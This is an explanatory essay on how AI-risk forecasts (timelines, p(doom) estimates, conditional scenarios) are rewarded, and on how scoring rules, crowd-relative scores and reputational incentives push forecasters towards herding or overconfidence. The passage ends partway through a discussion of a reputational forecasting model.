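# Incentives and penalties for overconfident long-range forecasts of AI risk

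## What AI-risk forecasts claim, and how forecasters are rewarded

AI-risk forecasts assign dates and probabilities to the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence and to the harm it might do, up to and including human extinction. The forecasters include researchers at AI companies, academics, independent analysts, and generalists who also forecast elections and wars. Their estimates influence politics. Even Normal Tech, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, accepts that a trustworthy estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make the problem a top priority for society.

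Forecasters gain money, jobs, attention or influence over policy from their forecasts. These rewards can encourage them to report an honest probability, to herd or to exaggerate. Herding means moving a stated forecast towards the consensus to gain a reward, and exaggeration means moving it away from the consensus or towards certainty for the same reason. Which behaviour the rewards favour depends on what the forecast claims and whether anyone can check it.

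### Timelines, probabilities by a date, and conditional forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. The forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* started a long dispute about how to judge such predictions.

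A timeline is best given as a probability for each date, because a single year leaves out much of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, economists and others. In April and May 2026 it asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a tolerable cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one person held all these median views, their overall probabilities would be 80% of those figures, or 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That person would not think the event more likely than not until some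 date after 2050, the year that people quote.

A forecast's milestone matters as much as its date, because a forecast of "2027" that names no milestone can't be scored. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things that people mean by a timeline, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and until everyone is dead.

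In September 2026, a forecast of the probability of catastrophe by a given date, often shortened to "p(doom)", made news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with human lives. The next day, 9 September, his colleague Evan Hubinger backed him on the social network X. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in the CBS News article *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

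The forecast needs clarifying before anyone can score it. ">10%" is a lower bound, which 11% and 90% both satisfy. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gives the deadline as "within the next decade" in the body but "this decade" in the summary above it, a difference of about six years. Hubinger was also referring to future systems. International Business Times, in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, reports a follow-up in which he called the risk from current models low and said that he feared superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself.

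The event needs a definition too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported on 17 November that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth and people who want to stop them are powerless to do so. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could leave survivors. His 10% and Hubinger's therefore refer to different events as well as different periods.

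A conditional forecast gives the chance of catastrophe if a stated condition is met. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The median expert answered as follows.

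| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster can turn conditional forecasts into an overall one by multiplying the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the panel's first survey, experts on average gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the moderate scenario carries a risk between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. (This illustrates the method and is not a finding of the panel, because the two surveys are months apart and one figure is an average while the other is a median.) Two people who agree on every cell of the table can still differ threefold on the total because they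 disagree about how fast AI will progress. Someone who gives the rapid scenario 90% and the slow one 10% arrives at 9.2%, while someone with the opposite weights arrives at 2.8%.

Christiano has also made a conditional forecast. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This is compatible with his 10% for the coming year, since it covers a longer period and assumes no precautions. Like all conditional forecasts, it can't be tested if its condition is never met, for instance because governments slow development.

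### Calibration and overconfidence

A forecasting question resolves when its answer is known and people can score the forecasts on it. Once many of a forecaster's questions have resolved, people can measure her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happened. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance will have happened.

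In this invented example, a forecaster has answered 100 questions, each about whether a particular AI-related harm will occur before the end of the year.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 7 | 35% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 13 | 65% |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 16 | 80% |

Her forecasts were accurate on average, with probabilities that implied 41 harmful events when 42 took place. But she was overconfident at the extremes. Harms that she all but ruled out happened three times as often as she predicted, and harms that she thought nearly certain failed to happen four times as often as she predicted. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or more events in the top row only about 1.4% of the time, and 16 or fewer in the bottom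 row about 1.6% of the time. The middle rows are each off by one event, which is well within chance.

This is overconfidence, which means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1, or giving narrower ranges, than one's record or evidence warrants. Forecasters can be overconfident about either disaster or safety. The one in the table was too sure of disaster in the bottom row and too sure of safety in the top row. A forecast of "almost certainly by 2030" needs the same kind of evidence as one of "almost certainly never" and should be tested the same way.

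Some recent forecasts of AI progress have been criticised as too slow and others as too fast. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert on LEAP expected the best such figure at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report three months later. By contrast, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the best-known fast forecasts greatly overstate the tasks that AI can finish in real research work. None of these cases proves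 overconfidence by itself, because events given a 4% chance should happen occasionally, and a forecaster's median can be too low without the range around it being too narrow.

### Extremity, boldness and the consensus

Extremity is how close a stated probability is to 0 or 1. Boldness is how far a forecast departs from the consensus, meaning the average or median forecast of the relevant group at the time. A forecast can have either without the other, though people confuse the two. A forecaster who says 50% when the consensus is 5% is very bold, even though 50% is the least extreme probability. If everyone says 1%, a forecaster who also says 1% is making an extreme forecast that isn't bold, and she is still overconfident if 1% is too low.

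How bold a forecast is depends on the group it is compared with, so a forecaster who wants to herd must first decide whose approval to seek. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, remarks that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "in some circles" not an extreme position. That figure is thirty times the 1% that LEAP's median expert gives a lesser catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. AI researchers as a whole may not have much of a consensus to depart from. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of them put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. Hubinger's figure looks unremarkable among these researchers but bold on the LEAP panel.

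Superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, serve as a benchmark throughout this literature. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of those on LEAP qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency; others earned the title on a public forecasting site. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with specialists on the risks of the century, although the superforecasters had earned their records on short-range questions.

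### What forecasters receive

The rewards fall into five groups.

- Payment by score. An organiser pays more for more accurate forecasts, usually under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating what she believes. LEAP ties some rewards to such rules, on top of a flat fee that comes to $166.67 per survey for experts.
- Prizes by rank. Here the forecaster has to beat other people. The Social Science Prediction Platform, in *About the Forecasting Panel*, offers its panelists $200 for each half-year of participation and a further $300 only to those in the top accuracy tier.
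- Employment. Forecasters want to be hired, promoted and kept on, and employers have interests of their own. Coxon says that senior people at the laboratories tone down their fears in the press "to sound sensible". The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspects the reverse, that some of the alarm could be marketing before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Both remarks, which the International Business Times reports, are impressions, and they point in opposite directions.
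- Public standing and influence. Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026, recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly and who prospered by advertising his successes. Position can substitute for a record: the magazine Prospect complains that the press treats warnings from inside the AI industry with credulity and sidelines its critics. Many forecasters also want a policy. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post as their forecast, so they gain if readers believe it, just as a company that opposes regulation gains from a low number.
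- Bets. Two people who disagree stake money on the outcome. Someone who risks $10 to win $90 breaks even if the event has a 10% chance, so a willingness to take the bet says something about her belief.

Scores, prizes and bets generally wait for resolution. A job offer or an interview can arrive the same week as the forecast.

### Why AI risk is hard to score

One obstacle to rewarding forecasters for accuracy is the long wait for outcomes. The decade covered by Hubinger's forecast ends in September 2036, and some of LEAP's questions run to 2100, beyond the working lives of nearly everyone who answered them. Murphy and colleagues also ask the same people short-range questions, hoping to learn whether those who are accurate over months hold particular beliefs about the coming decades.

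There are also few independent cases. A car insurer can consult thousands of past accidents, but Normal Tech argues that extinction by AI has no comparable past events from which to calculate a frequency. Having a thousand forecasters does not help, because they are all forecasting the same event. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance per decade and another gives it 1%. A decade without catastrophe has a probability of 90% on the first view and 99% on the second, so it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. It would take 32 such decades, each independent of the others, to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Smaller disasters are more frequent, which is partly why the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Harford describes, forecasts losses of a thousand lives or more. It is open to dispute, though, how much a disaster that kills a thousand people reveals about the chance of one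 that kills eight billion.

Finally, if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to reward the forecaster who had warned of it or penalize the one who had dismissed it. Forecasters are usually tested by fixing a measurable event, setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Anyone who checks Hubinger's forecast in 2036 will have survived, so a lower number would have scored better.

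## How steep the penalty for a wrong forecast must be

Suppose a question resolves while people still care about the answer, so an organiser can pay forecasters for accuracy and charge them for errors. The simplest rule that makes the charge proportional to the boldness of the forecast rewards people for claiming a certainty they don't have, although such a rule seems fair. Whether a proportional charge keeps forecasters honest depends on what the organiser measures boldness from and how quickly the charge grows.

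### A penalty equal to the error

In the simplest version, the penalty is the difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 70% and says so, her penalty is 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100% instead, her penalty is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, so her expected penalty falls to 0.30.

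Someone who believes an event has probability p and forecasts q expects to lose p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). If p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so raising q lowers her expected loss and she does best by saying 100%. If p is below one half, she does best by saying 0%. A forecaster who believes an AI catastrophe has a 30% chance would have to call it impossible to get her best expected score, and one who believes it has a 60% chance would have to call it certain.

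The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses a die to show how a scoring rule can reward overconfidence. Under the rule, a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she is asked whether a fair die will show a six, she scores 0.72 on average with the honest answer of 17%, but 0.80 if she says 5%.

A larger penalty for errors doesn't stop a forecaster from exaggerating if it is proportional to the probability she states. It only changes the belief at which she switches from forecasting 0% to forecasting 100%. Suppose she states a probability q, and the organiser pays her q if the event happens and charges her 9q if it doesn't. If she believes the true probability is p, her expected reward is q(p − 9(1 − p)), which rises with q when p is above 90% and falls with q when p is below it. Someone who believes 91% will therefore say 100%, and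 someone who believes 89% will say 0%.

### Squaring the error

Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster loses the square of the gap. For someone who believes 70%, the two rules compare as follows.

| Stated probability | Expected loss, plain gap | Expected loss, squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

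Under a squared penalty, a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting her true probability, whatever she believes. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can't change it. The second term is the extra expected loss from misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p and is the same for overstating and understating by the same amount. This extra loss is very small for small distortions. For example, shifting her forecast by ten percentage points adds 0.01.

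### The ratio that keeps a forecaster honest

The quadratic rule is one of many proper scoring rules, and a short derivation gives the property that they share. Let W(q) be the forecaster's reward if the event happens and C(q) her penalty if it doesn't. She expects pW(q) − (1 − p)C(q). If she raises q by a small step, she expects to gain p times the increase in W and to lose (1 − p) times the increase in C. She will stop at her true belief only if these two amounts are equal when q = p, which requires

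increase in penalty ÷ increase in reward = p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds she gives the event. At a belief of 50%, a small increase in confidence must add as much to the penalty as to the reward. At 90% it must add 9 times as much to the penalty, at 99% 99 times as much, and at 99.9% 999 times as much. The same holds for forecasters who are confident that the event won't happen. A forecaster at 5% who lowers her forecast slightly must risk 19 times what she stands to gain, and one at 1% must risk 99 times.

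*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) builds on earlier work in statistics to describe every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question. An organiser can make one from any smooth function g(q) that curves upwards, where q is the probability the forecaster reports. Raising q slightly then increases her score at a rate of (1 − q)g″(q) if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of q·g″(q) if it doesn't, where g″ measures how sharply the function curves. The loss is always q/(1 − q) times the gain, whatever g is. If she believes the probability is p, her expected gain from raising q is proportional to (p − q)g″(q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so her expected score is highest when she reports p.

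The organiser can choose g″, which sets how much money depends on getting each part of the scale right, but she can't choose the ratio. A penalty that grows in proportion to confidence has a ratio of 1 everywhere, which is correct at 50% but too lenient for anyone more confident than that.

The derivation assumes that the forecaster wants the highest average score and that a point is worth the same in both outcomes. Prizes for the top few places violate the first assumption. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that the second fails when scores arrive sooner in one outcome than in the other.

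### Quadratic and logarithmic penalties near certainty

Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster loses −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability she gave to what happened. She loses one bit if she gave it 50%, two bits if 25%, and one more each time the probability halves. Both this rule and the quadratic one have the correct ratio, but they give very different penalties for near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong.

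| Stated probability | Quadratic loss if right | Quadratic loss if wrong | Logarithmic loss if right (bits) | Logarithmic loss if wrong (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.014 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.0014 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

A forecaster who raises her forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.018 to her quadratic penalty if she is wrong and reduces it by only 0.0001 if she is right. The ratio of loss to gain is still correct, but both amounts are so small that she may not care about either. Under the logarithmic rule, the same change adds 3.3 bits to her penalty if she is wrong.

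The difference between the quadratic and logarithmic rules matters for AI risk because so many of the forecasts are close to zero. If someone believes an event has a 50% chance and says 59%, the error adds 0.0081 to her expected penalty under the quadratic rule and 0.024 bits under the logarithmic rule. If she believes 90% and says 99%, the quadratic rule adds the same 0.0081, but the logarithmic rule adds 0.21 bits, about nine times as much as before. Now suppose she believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance and says 0.01%, understating the danger a hundredfold. This adds 0.0001 under the quadratic rule, about an eightieth of the penalty for saying 59% instead of 50%, but 0.052 bits under the logarithmic rule, more than twice the penalty for that same error.

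Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences. But the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single confident error could outweigh years of good forecasts, and a forecaster who said 0% about something that happened could never recover. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. That range excludes some serious opinions about AI, including the LEAP experts' median of 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. It also prevents the scores from distinguishing someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand from someone who thinks it is one in a million.

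### Charging for extremity and charging for dissent

So far the penalty has depended only on the stated probability and the outcome. An organiser can also account for boldness by subtracting the consensus forecast's score from the forecaster's. With logarithmic scores and a consensus of 5%, a forecaster who gives the event a probability of q gains log₂(q/0.05) if it happens and log₂((1 − q)/0.95) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss.

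| Stated probability | Gain over consensus if the event happens (bits) | Gain over consensus if it doesn't (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.6 | +0.07 |
| 1% | −2.3 | +0.06 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| 95% | +4.2 | −4.2 |

The forecaster who says 50% gains 3.3 bits if the event happens and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. If she believes her number, she expects to gain 1.2 bits by stating it, and she comes out ahead of the consensus in the long run as long as the true chance is above about 22%. Raising her forecast to 95% would add only 0.9 bits to her gain if the event happens, but 3.3 bits to her loss if it doesn't. The forecaster who says 0.1% is less than five percentage points from the consensus, and few people would call her bold, but she could lose six times as much as the one who said 50%.

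A wrong forecast should carry a heavy penalty for being extreme, but none for departing from the consensus. Subtracting the consensus score from the forecaster's own doesn't change what she should report, because she can't control the consensus score. It only shifts the scale so that matching the consensus scores zero. An honest forecaster who disagrees with the consensus always expects a positive score, and she expects a higher one the more she disagrees.

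An extra fine for dissent would encourage herding. If the organiser uses the quadratic rule and adds a fine equal to the squared distance from the consensus, a forecaster who believes 50% when the consensus is 5% minimises her expected loss by saying 27.5%, halfway between the two. If the organiser collects the fine only when the event fails to happen, so that only people who raised a false alarm pay it, she says 35%, which still hides a third of her disagreement. A fine that only complacent forecasters pay when disaster strikes would push stated probabilities up in the same way.

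### Scores relative to the crowd in practice

In a market scoring rule, forecasters take turns revising a shared probability. Armantier and Treich explain that each one receives the score of her own forecast and pays the score of the forecast she replaced. If the previous forecast was 5% and she moves it to 50%, her gains and losses are those in the table. The payments between successive forecasters cancel out, so the organiser pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the last one. With logarithmic scores and an opening forecast of 50%, the organiser's payment can't exceed one bit per question, however many people take part. Several companies have adopted these rules for internal prediction markets, where there may be too few traders for an ordinary market to work.

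Metaculus compares every forecaster with all the others through its Peer score, which it has been phasing in since late 2023 to replace a comparison with the median forecast. At any moment while a question is open, the score is

Peer = 100 × (ln q − average of ln qⱼ),

where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what eventually happened, and the average covers the probabilities qⱼ that everyone else gave it. The site then averages the score over the time for which the question was due to stay open. Suppose that ten people say 5% and an eleventh says 50%. If the event happens, the dissenter gets +230 and the others get −23 each. If it doesn't, she gets −64 and the others get +6.4 each. The scores on a question always add up to zero. The limits on what people can enter mean that no one can gain or lose more than 691 points on a yes-or-no question.

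A forecaster can do well on such a score by copying. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the quadratic rule in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, enters their average of 40%. If the event happens, she loses 0.36 while they lose 0.40 on average. If it doesn't, she loses 0.16 while they lose 0.20 on average. Either way, her loss is 0.04 smaller than their average. Sempere and Lawsen argue that many such copies also make the crowd's forecast slower to change, because copiers rarely come back to update and their old numbers dilute the new ones.

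Copying the crowd's forecast isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone with no information of her own may well believe the crowd's figure, in which case she is learning from it rather than herding. But copying misleads the people who read the forecasts. If an eleventh forecaster copies the first ten, readers see eleven opinions when there are only ten. Metaculus deals with this by hiding the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

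Sempere and Lawsen also describe how averages reward forecasters for avoiding hard questions. Someone with an average quadratic loss of 0.09 does best to skip any question to which she gives a probability between 10% and 90%, since even an honest answer is expected to worsen her average. Subtracting the crowd's score partly solves this problem but creates another. If the crowd says 5% and she knows the event won't happen, she can improve on the crowd by only 0.0025. On a site that ranks people by their average advantage over the crowd, she may rank higher if she skips the question. Correctly predicting that a danger won't occur improves her score by almost nothing per question when most people already consider it unlikely, though many such predictions add up if the site uses totals.

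Scoring forecasters against each other can also make them less willing to share what they know, because rivals who learn from it will score better. Sempere and Lawsen point out that, in the extreme case, a forecaster could open fake accounts and enter bad forecasts on her own questions, which would improve her relative score without making anyone's forecasts more accurate.

### Why honest rules still draw answers towards 50%

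A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the highest average reward for reporting what they believe, but many people will accept a lower average for a steadier result. Suppose a rule pays one dollar minus the squared error. Someone who believes an event is 90% likely and reports 90% receives 99 cents if it happens and 19 cents if it doesn't. If she reports 83% instead, she receives 97 or 31 cents. This lowers her average payment by half a cent but raises her worst by 12 cents.

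How far she moves depends on how much she dislikes risk. If the value of money to her grows with its square root, so that four times the pay is only twice as good, then she does best by saying 83%. On the same assumption, someone who believes 99% says 96%, and someone who believes 5% says 10.5%. Risk aversion therefore makes confident predictions of disaster look less confident and small estimated chances of disaster look bigger. Armantier and Treich prove that risk aversion always moves forecasts towards 50% under rules that pay the same in both outcomes when the forecast is 50%, and that more risk-averse people move further.

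An experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, run in June 2009 and published in 2013, tested how the size of payments affects the probabilities people report. The 301 participants, most of them university students, each considered 30 events based on two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%. They chose from a table of payments based on the quadratic scoring rule, which did not mention probabilities. In the basic version, with a top payment of 4,000 CFA francs (a little under $9), the probabilities implied by their choices were too high for unlikely events, too low for likely ones, and about right near 50%. The bias grew when the payments were ten times larger, with a top prize slightly above a new graduate's monthly salary. When the payments were imaginary and everyone received a fixed fee, the answers were less biased but more erratic.

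Some participants also received a bonus if the event happened, regardless of their forecast. They reported lower probabilities, particularly for likely events. They would get the bonus if the event happened, and a low forecast protected them by earning them more if it didn't. An employee whose shares would rise sharply if powerful AI arrived early would have the same reason to understate the chance of that in a paid forecast, although her other motives might well lead her to overstate it. Armantier and Treich expect such outside interests to be far larger than forecasting payments in most real settings.

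If the organiser pays forecasters relative to the crowd, the direction of the bias changes. A forecaster who repeats the consensus is certain to get zero, so the safe answer is the consensus rather than 50%. Someone who cares only about her average payment has no reason to move toward the consensus, but Armantier and Treich's analysis implies that a risk-averse forecaster will report something between her belief and the consensus. In one standard model, with logarithmic scores and moderate risk aversion, someone who believes 50% against a consensus of 5% would report about 19%.

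Economists have tried to remove the effect of risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever she thinks about risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the most popular rule of this kind on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each participant the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and asked her to report it. Her report q gave her a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue, so she had the best chance of winning if she repeated the number she had been told.

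Each main group had about 60 people. The groups differed in what they knew about the payments, but all of them heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

| What participants saw | Wrong reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Wrong reports between the true chance and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full details of the payments | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 39.8% | 16.9% |
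| No figures for the payments | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Both columns are percentages of all reports made when the chance wasn't 50%. Seeing the exact incentives made people less truthful. In another group, participants learned about the payments only from each round's results, and the share of wrong reports across all questions rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Danz and colleagues found no sign that risk aversion was responsible, since participants who were more cautious in separate gambles were no more likely to misreport. The calculator helped, which suggests that some people had trouble combining the two chances of winning. Others may have wanted a better chance of winning if the less likely urn was selected. A participant who knew that the chance was 80% and reported 70% increased her chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue, while her overall chance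 fell only from 84% to 83%. Under any quadratic rule, a small misreport reduces the overall chance of winning only slightly. In the Burkina Faso experiment, people's answers were more biased when the same probabilities were harder to work out, which hints that risk aversion wasn't the only cause.

In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. Their experiments used small sums and inexperienced participants, and a forecaster who has seen hundreds of her own scores may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a technically correct rule is not enough. A simple improvement is to tell people truthfully that honesty pays best and leave out the table of payments. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about that because participants would have to trust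 a mechanism they can't inspect. They had good results with a compromise, a short verbal description of how the payment works without worked figures. With that description, 24.5% of all reports were wrong, compared with 41.5% with full details.

### How many questions it takes to detect overconfidence

The rules above work on averages, and a single result is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose someone gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen. This would occur 10% of the time if her 90% claims were accurate, and 30% of the time if such events happened only 70% of the time. A miss is therefore three times as likely if she is overconfident. A reader who had thought it 20% likely that she was this overconfident should now think it about 43% likely. A hit would be only about 1.3 times as likely if her claims were accurate as if she were overconfident.

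Critics can also choose which wrong forecast to write about. If ten well-calibrated forecasters each make one independent forecast with 90% confidence, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will be wrong.

To do better than this, a critic could set up a proper test. She assumes that the 90% claims are accurate and rejects that assumption only if there are so many misses that an accurate forecaster would produce them less than 5% of the time. She also wants to catch a forecaster whose true rate is 70% at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation gives

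n = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 19.3,

or about 20 questions. The approximation is slightly optimistic. With exactly 20 questions she would have to draw the line at five misses, which catches the overconfident forecaster 76% of the time. She needs 25 questions and a line at six misses to reach 80%.

Subtler errors take longer to find. It takes about 70 questions to tell that events given a 90% chance actually happen 80% of the time, and more than 200 to tell that events given a 1% chance happen 3% of the time. People who confidently play down rare dangers can therefore be badly wrong for a long time before their record shows it, and so can people who are 99% sure of disaster.

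All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI generally aren't. Twenty forecasts about what AI will be able to do by next December may all fail if progress is slower than expected, or all come true if it is faster. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information about the forecaster's hit rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are equivalent to about four independent ones, and even thousands are equivalent to no more than 1/r, which is five. A critic therefore needs questions from different years, or about matters that don't all depend on the same trend. Metaculus typically gives less weight to a tournament question that is highly correlated with others, which limits the effect of one lucky or unlucky guess but doesn't add information about the forecaster's hit rate.

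### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Even a long record of good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster knows much about her subject. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather. This works only if she knows the average and it stays the same.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster needs neither condition if she can use chance. If her method doesn't involve chance, an opponent who knows it and controls the weather can make it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keep it dry whenever she says 50% or more, so her forecasts will be very badly calibrated. But if she picks at random between two neighbouring probabilities, such as 49% and 51%, and the opponent doesn't know which she will pick, he can't make every forecast wrong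 in the same direction. By adjusting her random choices to correct the errors in her record so far, she can make her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes over a long enough series, whatever the weather does.

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that examines a finite series of forecasts and outcomes, provided that someone who knows the true probabilities will almost always pass. His argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could almost always pass by repeating them. A classic theorem about games with two opposed players then implies that the order of moves doesn't matter as long as the players can randomise. So there must be a random strategy that almost always passes the test whatever nature does, and someone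 who knows nothing about the subject could use it.

The theorems concern tests of one person's record on its own. An organiser who scores two people on the same questions with a proper rule can still reward knowledge, because no one can expect to outscore a person who states the true probabilities. The theorems don't show that bad calibration is harmless, since an overconfident forecaster who fails a test over many independent questions could have avoided failing by being less sure. Nor do they suggest that real forecasters with good records are using such strategies, which require long series of questions and a lot of calculation.

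If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average quadratic loss of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 90% to 30 of the events, of which 27 happen, and about 4% to the other 70, of which 3 happen. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts are far more extreme and her average loss is 0.056.

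## Reputation as a cause of herding and of exaggeration

Most people who forecast AI risk in public are never scored. They get jobs and attention based on how well informed readers, employers and funders think they are. This audience decides the penalty for a wrong forecast afterwards, using whatever it knows by then, rather than following a formula set in advance. Economists have studied this arrangement since about 1990, mostly among stock analysts and economic forecasters, and have found that it can push forecasts towards the consensus or away from it.

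### Why wanting to look well informed distorts a forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that under quite ordinary assumptions, trying to be accurate is not the best way for a forecaster to look accurate. In their model, a forecaster and her audience start with the same public information, which gives a central estimate of some unknown quantity and the uncertainty around it. She then receives a private signal, which is evidence that only she has and which equals the truth plus a random error, and announces a forecast. Skilled forecasters receive signals closer to the truth, but nobody, including the forecaster, knows her skill beforehand. Later everyone learns the truth, and the audience uses it and her forecast to judge how good her private evidence tends to be.

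Her honest forecast is a weighted average. If the public estimate is μ with precision ν, and her signal is s with precision τ (precision is one divided by the variance), then

honest forecast = (τs + νμ)/(τ + ν).

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the year in which AI will reach some stated capability. The consensus estimate is 2045, and her own evidence points to 2030. Since each has a standard deviation of ten years, her honest forecast is the midpoint, mid-2037.

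An audience that trusts the forecaster will take mid-2037 as her honest opinion. It also knows that she averaged her own evidence with the 2045 date that everyone already had, so it can work out that her evidence pointed to 2030. When the capability arrives, the audience will judge her evidence by comparing the arrival date with 2030. She expects the capability around mid-2037, so she expects her evidence to look seven and a half years too early.

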